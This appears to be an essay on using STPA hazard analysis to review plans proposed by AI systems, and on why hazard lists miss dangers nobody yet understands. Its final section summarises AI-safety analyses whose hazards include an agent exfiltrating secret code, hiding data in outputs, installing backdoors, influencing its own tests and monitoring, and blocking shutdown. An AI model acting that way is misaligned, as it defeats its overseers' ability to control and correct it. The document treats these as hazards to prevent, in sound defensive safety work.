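# Deriving safety constraints for AI plans in fields where the hazards are unknown

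## How STPA derives safety constraints from losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst begins with the outcomes that people want to avoid, names the states of the system that could lead to them, and turns each state into a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy.

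STPA comes from systems engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) traces her work on it to a discouraging time around 2000, when engineers were diligently analysing safety with little visible effect on accidents. The working manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) reports that aviation, defence and car companies now use STPA widely, and the process industry less so. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), the cross-industry standard keeps the method's four major steps and requires a documented product from each sub-step.

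STPA might also be useful for reviewing plans that AI systems draw up. Suppose an AI system (the planner) proposes a plan in science or strategy, and the people who must approve or reject it are worse at planning than the planner. They may not be able to follow why the plan should work, but they might still be able to say what must not happen.

### Safety as a problem of control

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson claims that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, where "control" covers anything that keeps the behaviour within safe limits, including interlocks, operating procedures, regulation and insurance. Control can be lost when a part breaks, but also when parts that all work exactly as specified interact dangerously. An older theory treats an accident as a chain of failures. For example,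 moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts and the fragments injure someone. Under that theory, engineers prevent accidents by stopping parts from failing or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson accepts that some accidents happen this way, but she regards the chain as a special case.

The Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Deploying the legs also made the sensors send false signals. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An inspector checking each part separately would have had trouble finding a broken one.

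### From losses to hazards

The first step of an STPA starts with identifying losses. The Handbook says a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". This can be life, health, property, a clean environment, a mission, a reputation, a secret, or anything else they find unacceptable to lose. The analyst identifies the stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and restates each value as a loss. For an aircraft, the list includes loss of life or injury to people (L-1), loss of or damage to the vehicle (L-2), loss of the mission (L-4), and loss of customer satisfaction (L-5). Causes such as "brake failure" or "human error" do not belong on the list because later steps identify them.

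Next the analyst draws a boundary around the system. The system includes the things that the designers have some control over, and the rest is environment. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to show why the boundary matters. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest city is. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss.

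A hazard is therefore a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. The Handbook's first aircraft hazard, H-1, is "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". Two aircraft that pass too close to each other may well both land safely, but the state is still a hazard because they would collide in the worst conditions the analyst is willing to consider.

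Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard:

- It is a state or condition of the whole system. A storm does not qualify, because it belongs to the environment, and neither does a hydraulic leak, because it is a cause inside one component.
- There is some worst-case environment in which it will lead to a loss. The loss need not follow every time: a chemical plant may release toxic gas on a day when the wind carries it away from people.
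- It is a state that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" could arguably lead to a loss, but nobody would build aircraft in order to keep them out of the air.

Without the third criterion, the list of hazards would fill up with states that the system needs in order to do its job, because almost every accident has normal operation among its preconditions. The Handbook also warns about wording and level of detail, and gives a rule of thumb that the list should rarely go beyond seven to ten hazards.

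### From hazards to constraints

Once the hazards are listed, the analyst can derive system-level constraints from them. A constraint specifies the state the system must be in, or how it must behave, to prevent a hazard. Leveson and Thomas write that to get one, the analyst should "simply invert the condition". The constraint keeps the system named in the hazard statement, replaces the unsafe condition with what must hold instead, and refers back to the hazard, which is itself linked to the losses that could follow.

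Hazard H-1 is that an aircraft violates minimum separation. Inverting it gives safety constraint SC-1, which requires aircraft to satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) inverts hazards in the same way for systems that otherwise have little in common.

| System | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Violate minimum separation standards | Must satisfy minimum separation standards |
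| Chemical plant | Releases toxic chemicals into the atmosphere | Must not release toxic chemicals into the atmosphere |
| Food products | Contain pathogens while on sale | Must not go on sale with pathogens in them |

Every constraint refers back to its hazard, and every hazard to its losses, so a reader can always find out whose interest a constraint protects. These links need not be one to one. A single constraint may prevent several hazards, and H-1 is linked to four losses.

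Losses can include the failure to do something useful. Thomas's medical example is a pump with which patients give themselves painkillers. One loss is death or serious injury, and the corresponding hazard is an opioid overdose. Another loss is unrelieved pain, and the corresponding hazard is an under-dose. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, so the dose has both an upper and a lower limit. A pump that never delivered any painkiller would be unsafe because it would violate the lower limit.

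Other constraints apply when prevention fails. If the hazard occurs, something must happen to prevent or minimise the loss. For aircraft, SC-3 requires that if two aircraft violate minimum separation, someone or something must detect the violation and take measures to prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas deliberately avoid specifying a collision avoidance system in SC-3. They argue that naming a solution so early can lead engineers to overlook better ones.

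An analyst can refine a hazard that is too coarse to guide a design. For example, the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground can be broken down into problems of deceleration, acceleration and steering. One resulting constraint, which the Handbook states with placeholders, is that the aircraft must decelerate within "TBD seconds" of landing at a rate of "at least TBD m/s²". Inverting a hazard gives the form of a constraint, but someone with knowledge of runways and brakes has to supply the numbers.

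### The later steps

In the remaining three steps, the analyst looks for ways the system could break its constraints. The second step is to model the system as a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. For an aircraft, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the automation, the automation operates the physical equipment, and feedback travels back up. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the state of what it controls, and accidents often begin when that picture is wrong.

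The third step identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The Handbook's running example is an automatic brake controller, which can fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. In these four types, a command is not given when needed, given when it creates a hazard, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete.

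In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe what could cause an unsafe or badly executed action. In one scenario, the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway instead of spinning up, so the controller gets no indication of touchdown and the brakes stay off.

If an analyst finds an unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing from the list, and the Handbook advises going back to add it. This guards against omissions only if the analyst can recognise the action as unsafe without help from the list.

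### Why the direction of the analysis matters

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard older method, works in the opposite direction from STPA, starting with component failures and moving to their effects. The analyst divides the system into components, asks how each could fail, estimates how likely each failure is and combines the results. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the usual method in the chemical industry, a team searches for deviations from intended operation, such as no flow in a pipe that should have some. Methods like these need a fairly detailed design and people who understand it.

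They also need accurate failure estimates. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Someone reviewing a plan from a more capable planner would struggle to work up from its parts, because they may not know what the parts are for, which of them matter, or what it would mean for one to fail. Deriving a constraint from losses and hazards requires less knowledge of the plan. SC-1, for example, specifies only an outcome, so it stays the same whether controllers keep aircraft apart by radio, by radar or by a method nobody has thought of yet. In principle, a reviewer could write it before seeing the plan, much as engineers can start an STPA before a design exists.

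The Handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA's top-down method found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more. Leveson is more guarded in her 2026 article, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the best of them. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team had produced 436 actions but missed a flaw that contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, identified its causes.

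*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration, with others from NASA and from foreign and international aviation bodies, used STPA to find flaws in real aircraft systems that professional teams using current methods had missed. The findings come from participant surveys, and no one applied the method to a full certification project. Thomas also co-wrote the Handbook.

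This is decent evidence that STPA finds causes that other methods miss. But a hydrogen fire in a fertiliser plant and an aircraft that its crew cannot control are already familiar dangers, so the analysts only had to find new ways they could happen.

### An AI plan as a set of proposed actions

An AI system's plan fits this scheme fairly well. The plan is a set of proposed control actions, the planner is a controller, and the reviewer is a higher-level controller with the authority to reject the plan. If an AI system proposed a new pattern of arrivals for a busy airport, the reviewers might not know why it landed more aircraft per hour than the old one. They could still compute the distance between every pair of aircraft at every moment and reject the plan if any pair came too close.

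In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the first steps of STPA to a small case of this kind. Their planner is a calendar agent, a language model that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, the agent moves a meeting that clashes with the user's clinic appointment and reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to colleagues. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information, and the requirement is that notification emails must leave out such information unless the user authorises sharing it. The researchers then formalise this as a rule that no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient.

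In their design, software outside the agent intercepts each proposed action and checks it against the rules. It then blocks the action, allows it, or, if the case is ambiguous, refers it to the user. So far they have tested the idea only in a formal model. An automated search through step sequences of limited length quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place.

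Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because, they argue, it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. A planner in science or strategy has about as wide a scope as an agent can have, and its reviewers may not know the field as well as everyone knows calendars.

An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, illustrates the possible effects of that shortage. In 2014, operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system shut the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. In Leveson's account, the safety features all worked as designed. Designers and operators believed that the two substances could not react and that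 a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

The hazard at Moerdijk, a runaway reaction, already had a name. Leveson uses it as a standard example of a hazard in a chemical plant, and the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, so somebody could have known. A plan in a new field of science might lead to a dangerous state that has no name and has caused no earlier incidents. Inverting a hazard into a safety constraint is easy once someone has written the hazard down, but that leaves open what a reviewer can invert when nobody knows what the hazards are.

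## What the analyst must already know to list the hazards

Before a reviewer can invert a hazard, somebody has to recognise it as one. Writing the Handbook's definition as a formula shows what this takes. Let S be the set of states that the system can be in. Let E be the set of environments that the analyst is willing to consider. Let f stand for the dynamics, the laws that fix what happens to a system in state s and environment e, and let L be the set of outcomes that stakeholders count as losses. The hazardous states are then

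H = { s ∈ S : f(s, e) ∈ L for at least one e ∈ E }

A state is a hazard if it leads to a loss in at least one environment under consideration. The Handbook's third criterion then excludes any state the system must be in to do its job.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 250 metres per second, so the gap between them closes at 500 metres per second. In the worst visibility the analyst will consider, the crews need 20 seconds to see each other and turn away. The aircraft will then collide if they are less than 500 × 20 = 10,000 metres apart, so the hazard is any separation under 10 kilometres. To calculate that distance, the analyst needed variables that describe the state (distance and speed), a set of environments (the range of visibility) and laws that connect them to a collision (how fast the gap closes and how quickly aircraft turn).

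### Variables, environments and laws

An analyst who had never met fog might assume that crews need only 12 seconds, and put the limit at 6 kilometres. Two aircraft 8 kilometres apart would then be in danger and within the rules. Leaving out environments always errs in this direction. Any state that leads to a loss in some environment on a short list also does so on a longer list that contains the short one, so a missing environment can hide hazards but never add false ones. (With no limit on E the trouble is the opposite, since almost any state could then end in a loss.)

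Such an omission can be quite ordinary. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. One day the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Everybody in the area knew about ferries, but apparently nobody had thought of a ferry as an environment for the device. In an unfamiliar field, the analyst may have no way to think of the relevant environment. For example, nobody can list the conditions on an unexplored moon with much confidence before a mission has gone there to find them out.

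Missing variables are harder to notice. If the analyst of the two aircraft records distance and speed but not size, the record doesn't distinguish a light aircraft behind a heavy jet, whose wake can roll it over, from a light aircraft behind another light one. The analyst then has to forbid both situations or allow both. Before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, a careful chemist could have recorded the weight, colour and composition of a lump of uranium ore and still had no variable for the radioactivity that made it dangerous. A variable can also be known but not adequately measured. Leveson writes that during the restart at Moerdijk, hotspots formed in the reactor, which had too few temperature sensors to detect them.

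The main error at Moerdijk, though, was a wrong law about ethylbenzene and the catalyst, which affected how people interpreted everything else. The operators took the alarms and pressure swings to be normal for a startup. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. Designers and operators assumed that the nitrogen flow was not critical, and the work instructions left it out.

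A reviewer of an AI system's plan could have all of these problems at once, plus another if the planner understands the world better than the reviewer does. The reviewer's hazard list still depends on the reviewer's own understanding. If the planner has discovered a variable that the reviewer doesn't know about, a safe plan and an unsafe one can look identical to the reviewer.

### Inversion passes every omission on

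Inverting the written hazard list, W, produces safety constraints that permit every state not on the list, which is the set S minus W. If a hazardous state in H is missing from W, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still reach that state.

Inverting a hazard into a constraint changes only the wording. It adds no information about the world, and inverting the constraints again would give back the original list, so the constraints are exactly as complete as the list. A reviewer checks a plan against the constraints, so the check is only as complete as the list too. A plan for the Moerdijk restart could have come with a thorough demonstration that it met every constraint, but that demonstration would have been no more reliable than the belief that the two substances were inert.

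### Whether losses are easier to list than hazards

STPA begins with losses, which seem much easier to list reliably than hazards. People know what they value without having studied chemistry, and "loss of life" means the same thing to a reviewer whether or not they understand the plan. If the list were reliable, the analysis would at least have a sound starting point.

An example in Leveson's 2011 book supports this surprisingly well. The designers of a spacecraft for exploring an outer planet's icy moon listed seven losses, A1 to A7. A3 is that biological agents from Earth kill or mutate organisms "(if they exist)" on any of the planet's moons. The designers could write down that killing such organisms would be unacceptable even though nobody knew whether they existed, what they were made of or what would harm them.

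The table sets out the book's links between hazards and losses, starting from the losses.

| Loss | Hazards that refer to it |
|---|---|
| A1: harm to humans or human assets on Earth | H5: exposure on Earth to toxic, radioactive or energetic parts of the hardware |
| A2: harm to humans or human assets off Earth | H6: the same exposure off Earth |
| A3: harm to organisms on the moons | None |
| A4: the mission does not collect its data | H1: inability to collect data |
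| A5: the data become unusable before anyone can fully investigate them | H2 and H3: inability to return or to use the data |
| A6: a later mission mistakes Earth organisms for native ones | H4: contamination of the moon with biological agents from Earth |
| A7: the mission causes another mission to fail | H7: other missions cannot use shared infrastructure |

No hazard refers to A3. This is probably a slip, and H4 should have referred to both losses, since microbes that could mislead a later mission could also kill whatever lives there. The slip does limited harm, because inverting H4 still forbids contamination. But Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking results by the losses they refer to. A team that did so here and had to cut costs would treat contamination only as a threat to the accuracy of later research, and overlook that it could wipe out the only other life anyone had found.

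The links make this sort of gap easy to find, since a clerk with no knowledge of biology could spot the empty row in the table. But checking for empty rows won't find a loss that nobody listed, because it has no row. The spacecraft's list may contain an example. A1 covers humans and human assets, while H5 covers "Earth life", so whoever wrote H5 seems to have cared about animals and plants that A1 leaves out (unless they count as assets). The reference from H5 to A1 is present and looks correct, so only someone who compares the wording and already thinks that wildlife matters would see that a loss may be missing.

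Analysts also need factual knowledge to decide which losses to list and how severe each one is. The designers could include A3 because they knew that a spacecraft can carry microbes from Earth. Leveson's list of losses for a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat tiles puts damage to the robot at the lowest of three severity levels, on the stated assumption that there is a backup plan for servicing the tiles. Without a backup, the same damage might delay a launch, which is one level higher.

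The broadest losses avoid most of these difficulties, since "death or injury" covers people harmed by causes that nobody has discovered yet. But they leave the factual work to the next step, identifying hazards. One of the tile robot's hazards is contact between a human and DMES, a waterproofing chemical. An analyst needs toxicology to get from "injury" to "contact with DMES", and can't get there by reflecting on what they value. A list of losses can therefore be nearly complete and still give a reviewer in a new field almost nothing to invert into safety constraints.

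### Losses stated in concepts that a better theory replaces

A list of losses can also fail when it includes a loss but states it in terms that no longer fit the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for artificial agents. An agent's ontology is its model of which states and objects exist, and its utility function gives each state in that model a value. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its utility function may refer to things that the new model does not contain. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious which states meet the goal.

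He proposes translating between the old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁. Let U be the utility function on O₀. The method looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, and gives each new state s the value U(φ(s)). To choose φ, it also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps so that each model, after translation, matches the other as closely as possible. In one of the comparisons, a program translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates the result back and measures how far it differs from the new model's prediction.

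De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent kept its goal. The program matched the new middle position to the old second and third positions with a probability of about half each, which did no harm because the agent did not care about the middle. If the agent had wanted to stay out of the second position, as a safety constraint might require, the translated rule would have made the new middle position about half forbidden, and someone would have had to decide how the agent should treat it.

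He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He adds that humans face the same kind of crisis. Loss A3 could cause such a crisis if the spacecraft found chemistry that copied itself without anything like a cell. The designers would have to decide whether destroying it counted as killing an organism, and they could not settle this from their list.

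De Blanc considers defining an agent's goals by its sensor readings, which stay well defined whatever theory the agent holds. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for the changes people want, and an agent might manipulate them. Defining a loss as a detector reading above some limit would have the same advantage and the same problem, particularly if the planner knew more about the detector than the reviewer did.

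This worry is stronger for some losses than for others. People could recognise a death before and after they learned that germs cause disease, so "loss of life" should remain usable after most changes of theory. "Contamination", "organism" and "damage to the environment" are less likely to remain usable, and a plan in a new science will probably need losses defined in such terms.

### Whether identifying hazards is usually easy

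Leveson writes in her 2011 book that "no tools exist for identifying hazards", and that the task takes domain expertise and depends on the subjective judgement of the people who construct the system. The good news, she writes, is that identifying hazards is usually not difficult, and that most of the mistakes and effort come in the later steps.

The later Handbook does not really change this. Its six tips for reviewing a list of hazards concern form, such as keeping the list short and making each hazard refer to the whole system, so an analyst could follow all six and still omit the worst hazard.

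Her remark that listing the hazards is usually easy fits the systems she discusses. The US Department of Defense prescribes four hazards for producers of nuclear weapons: a nuclear yield from an accident or a jettisoned weapon, deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, inadvertent arming or launch, and inadequate security. Anyone who knows what a nuclear weapon does could write a similar list in an afternoon, but physicists first had to find out what it does. The task is easy for people with domain expertise, so we can't infer from her remark that it will be easy in a field where nobody has that expertise yet.

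Even for a familiar part, the analyst must know the system around it to list the hazards. Leveson's example is an automatic door. In any setting, it should not close on a person. In a building, it should also open whenever someone asks, so that people can escape a fire. On a train, it must stay shut while the train is moving, but passengers must be able to get out between stations in an emergency. Nobody could derive these hazards by studying the door alone, and a reviewer who understood every part of an AI system's plan could miss a hazard in the same way.

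Leveson also writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. Much of this is reasonable, because people do choose where to draw the system's boundary, how finely to divide the hazards and which losses to care about. In terms of the formula, they choose L and how to describe S, but whether a given state then leads to a loss depends on f, which they don't choose. Stakeholders can therefore agree on a set that leaves out a real hazard, as at Moerdijk, where everyone agreed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

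### "Unknown unknowns" and the comparison studies

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that STPA as a whole can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. If the term meant hazards that nobody has the science to recognise, STPA would be well suited to plans in new fields.

Their examples suggest a more modest meaning. In one, a Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about this function, but an analyst who asked how the command to fire could release the wrong missile might have learned about it from the software's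 designers. Finding such hazards early is valuable, but it depends on collecting knowledge that people already have, and nobody has that knowledge about a reaction that no chemist has studied.

Comparisons between STPA and older methods support the same conclusion. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three equal groups. The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Fault tree analysis works back from a known accident or hazard to the events that could cause it. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to apply, understand or use. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took more time.

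The experiment measured effectiveness by counting those requirements. The students received documentation of each system's functions and design, and engineers have known for decades what can go wrong with a train door. So the experiment is some evidence that STPA produces more requirements for systems people already understand, but it did not test whether anyone would discover an unfamiliar hazard.

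Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study by Leveson and others that is more relevant to the claim about new hazards. It compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended process for assessing aircraft safety, on a wheel brake system. STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. This is only one case, and Leveson, who invented STPA, took part in the comparison. The possible accidents for a wheel brake system are also well known, so STPA probably found additional ways for known accidents to happen.

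The fertiliser plant comparison is better evidence because a real fire provided the test. The HAZOP team had missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to cut off when a unit called the methanator tripped. Leveson lists the other weaknesses that only the STPA team dealt with adequately, such as missing logic in automated controllers, conflicting commands from different controllers, and unchecked assumptions about operators. All of these are causes rather than hazards, and both teams already knew that hydrogen burns.

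In that study, the STPA team was less familiar with the plant than the HAZOP team and still found more, which might encourage a reviewer who knows less than the planner. The team could ask specific questions about the system as they came up, and the answers came from material that existed before the plant opened. So the later steps of STPA may need less expertise from the analyst than one would expect, provided that somebody can answer the questions. With an AI system's plan in a new science, the AI itself might be the one answering, and the reviewer would have limited means of checking its answers.

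### Uncertainty about the list itself

When a hazard list may be incomplete, a reviewer would like to know how much is likely to be missing. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, offers little help with this. Leveson writes in her 2026 article that STAMP defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas traditional methods use the probability and severity of failures. There are good reasons for that choice, as the estimate for the aircraft batteries showed, but under this definition a plan with excellent controls and an incomplete list of constraints can count as low risk.

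Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, examined how STAMP and another systems method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, deal with uncertainty and potential surprises. They concluded that both may reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of the system, but that they need to be supplemented with other approaches to adequately support decisions about risk. This seems right, and it matters more for a reviewer than for a designer. A designer can use a partial list of hazards to improve the system, but a reviewer's decision to approve or reject the plan depends heavily on whether the list covers nearly all of the hazards or half of them.

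Surfing Complexity's blog post *Battleshorts, exaptations, and the limits of STAMP* (2020) argues that STAMP wrongly assumes people can build a model at the design stage that is accurate enough to identify all the hazards. Its counterexamples are exaptations, a term from biology for features that take on a new function, as when a fin becomes a wing. In one, a railway driver used Twitter to communicate with his own organisation. A model of the railway's control structure would probably not have included Twitter as a channel. This is a fair objection to any claim of completeness, though an analyst can reply that a partial model is better than none.

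The most direct attempt to deal with the problem inside STPA is a checklist from Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), *Incorporating epistemic uncertainty into the safety assurance of socio-technical systems*. They argue that existing techniques tend to ignore unknown uncertainties, meaning gaps in knowledge that people are unaware of. They reviewed the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and sorted the causes they found under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The entries, such as "fatigue", "contamination" or "chemical", are deliberately abstract so that a team can interpret them for its own system. Leong et al. show how to add the checklist to an STPA, and warn that it is incomplete and that users should not rely on it too heavily.

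A prompt like this would help the junior engineer in the paper's opening example, who suspects that a pilot will have too much to do during a test flight but keeps quiet because he is not sure it matters. It would have helped less at Moerdijk, because even if the entry "chemical" had led someone to ask whether the catalyst could react with ethylbenzene, the experts would have said no.

Leveson and Thomas respond to worries about omissions by saying that analysts can go back and add hazards that later steps uncover. How well this works depends on why a hazard is missing. Call B the set of hazards that follow from the analyst's beliefs about variables, environments and laws, whether or not the analyst has worked them out. A real hazard missing from the written list W may still belong to B. In that case the analyst knows enough to infer the hazard but hasn't done so, as seems to have happened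 with the rental cars on the ferry. Later steps are good at finding such hazards because they make the analyst consider what each of the system's actions could lead to.

Other missing hazards also lie outside B. The analyst can consider the right action, follow its consequences carefully and still predict that nothing bad will happen. An STPA team at Moerdijk could have asked about an operator who adds too much heat during a restart, but based on the accepted chemistry, they would not have predicted a runaway reaction or added one to the list. The four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this does not help because they cover the ways a command can go wrong and take the hazards as given.

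Only new information can bring such a hazard into B. At Moerdijk, someone could have repeated the old reactivity test with the current catalyst, or asked the other Shell sites that had already had trouble with it. In a new field there may be no other sites to ask, so the information has to come from experiments or from what people learn and add to the list once the plan is under way.

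## Hazard lists written so far for advanced AI

Several research groups have applied STPA to advanced AI since 2025, and AI companies have published lists of the risks they watch for. These lists are a natural place to look for a way to identify hazards in a field that nobody understands yet, but most of their entries concern either how well people supervise an AI system or harm in areas such as computer security, where experts already know roughly what can go wrong.

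### A research agent that might leak secrets

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a language model agent that helps researchers inside an AI company. The agent plans and runs experiments, reads and writes files in a code repository, and browses the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), where the danger was that the agent would send the company's secret code to outsiders.

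He lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operational capacity. He notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders' losses, such as a threat to national security.

Mylius's analysis has 18 hazards, of which he prints four: the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders, sets up unauthorised communication channels, hides sensitive data in harmless-looking outputs, or installs backdoors in the company's systems. He assumes that a threat model, an earlier study of what the agent might attempt, had already identified these hazards, so his STPA did not have to discover them.

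The analysis produced its findings in its later steps. In one loss scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send out code but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, software sends the command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact and nothing checks whether the wipe worked.

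According to Mylius, STPA can identify causes like these that an unstructured analysis may miss. His evidence is that the original safety case sketch had not made them explicit. This is only weak evidence that STPA did better, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, no second team analysed the same system without STPA, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Everything STPA found was also a new route to a hazard already on the list.

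The agent's job is entirely research, but the analysis deliberately covers only code theft. If one of the agent's experiments produced something dangerous, none of the four published hazards would apply.

### Eight hazards for a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar system, an AI coding agent working inside a typical frontier AI company. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from documents real companies have published. They define loss of control as a state where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

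Their six losses are intellectual property, the integrity of the company's ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure and code. The table shortens their eight hazards and lists the facts an auditor would need to check each one.

| Hazard | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|
| H-1: the AI has more technical permissions than its task requires | The permissions and the task |
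| H-2: its outputs go into use without effective independent verification | The review process |
| H-3: monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering | The monitoring system |
| H-4: safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | The safeguards and the model's test results |
| H-5: someone gives the AI a problem beyond what it has been validated for | The record of validation |
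| H-6: the AI acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene | The speed of both |
| H-7: the AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Where those came from |
| H-8: dependencies on the AI prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | The deployment's design |

Everything in the right-hand column is inside the company because of where Carlucci and colleagues drew the system's boundary and whose losses they counted. They acknowledge that the developer's perspective appears to understate the stakes. They treat deaths, or loss of control over critical infrastructure, as losses at a higher level, that of society, and argue that mixing the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield useful requirements. That is a reasonable choice for auditing a company, but it means that if the AI's output killed members of the public, the deaths would count in the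 analysis only through their effect on the company's reputation, revenue or legal standing.

They also warn that other analysts would plausibly derive different sets of hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still depend on the analyst's judgements but let other people inspect them.

The analyses by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues both include intellectual property, reputation, money and legal trouble among the losses, but only Mylius includes research productivity and only Carlucci and colleagues include human control. The hazards differ more. The four that Mylius prints are things the agent does, while most of the eight in the table describe the arrangements around it. The studies' different purposes explain some of this, but a reviewer should still treat any single list as one of several that competent people could have written. Asking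 several analysts for separate lists would help to catch a hazard that at least one of them knows about, but not one unknown to all of them.

### What H-4 covers and what it misses

The full wording of H-4 is "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from it. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and keep the model out of operation until the safeguards have been validated.

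Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single number. Let c be the model's capability and g the highest capability that the safeguards can handle. H-4 is then the condition

c > g

Nothing in this condition refers to the field that the model works in. H-4 describes the state of oversight, so an analyst could write it for an agent that designs bridges, drugs or military strategy without knowing anything about them. This is a real advantage when nobody knows the field well. (Checking the condition may take some knowledge of the field, since it is hard to measure how good a model is at a science that no examiner has mastered.)

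The disadvantage is that a plan can be dangerous even when oversight works perfectly. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to design a coating that keeps bacteria out of water pipes. The agent has minimal permissions and conceals nothing, people can stop it at any moment, and its safeguards would suit a much stronger model. It proposes a coating that works well but breaks down after ten years in warm water into a poison unknown to toxicologists. The plan poisons people even though c stays below g throughout and H-4 therefore never occurs.

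H-5 does a little better. It occurs when the AI's task falls outside its "validated operational profile", the range of work for which someone has shown that it performs acceptably. The company must define that range, notice when a task falls outside it, and either stop the work or supervise it more closely until someone has validated the AI for the new task. A coating based on new chemistry would probably fall outside the range, so the reviewers would get a warning, but they would get the same warning about every plan in the new chemistry, including the harmless ones. To validate the AI for such work, testers would also need to know which results to worry about.

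H-2 similarly depends on the word "effective". An independent team could verify the coating's strength, cost and effect on bacteria, and still miss the poison because nobody knew to test for it.

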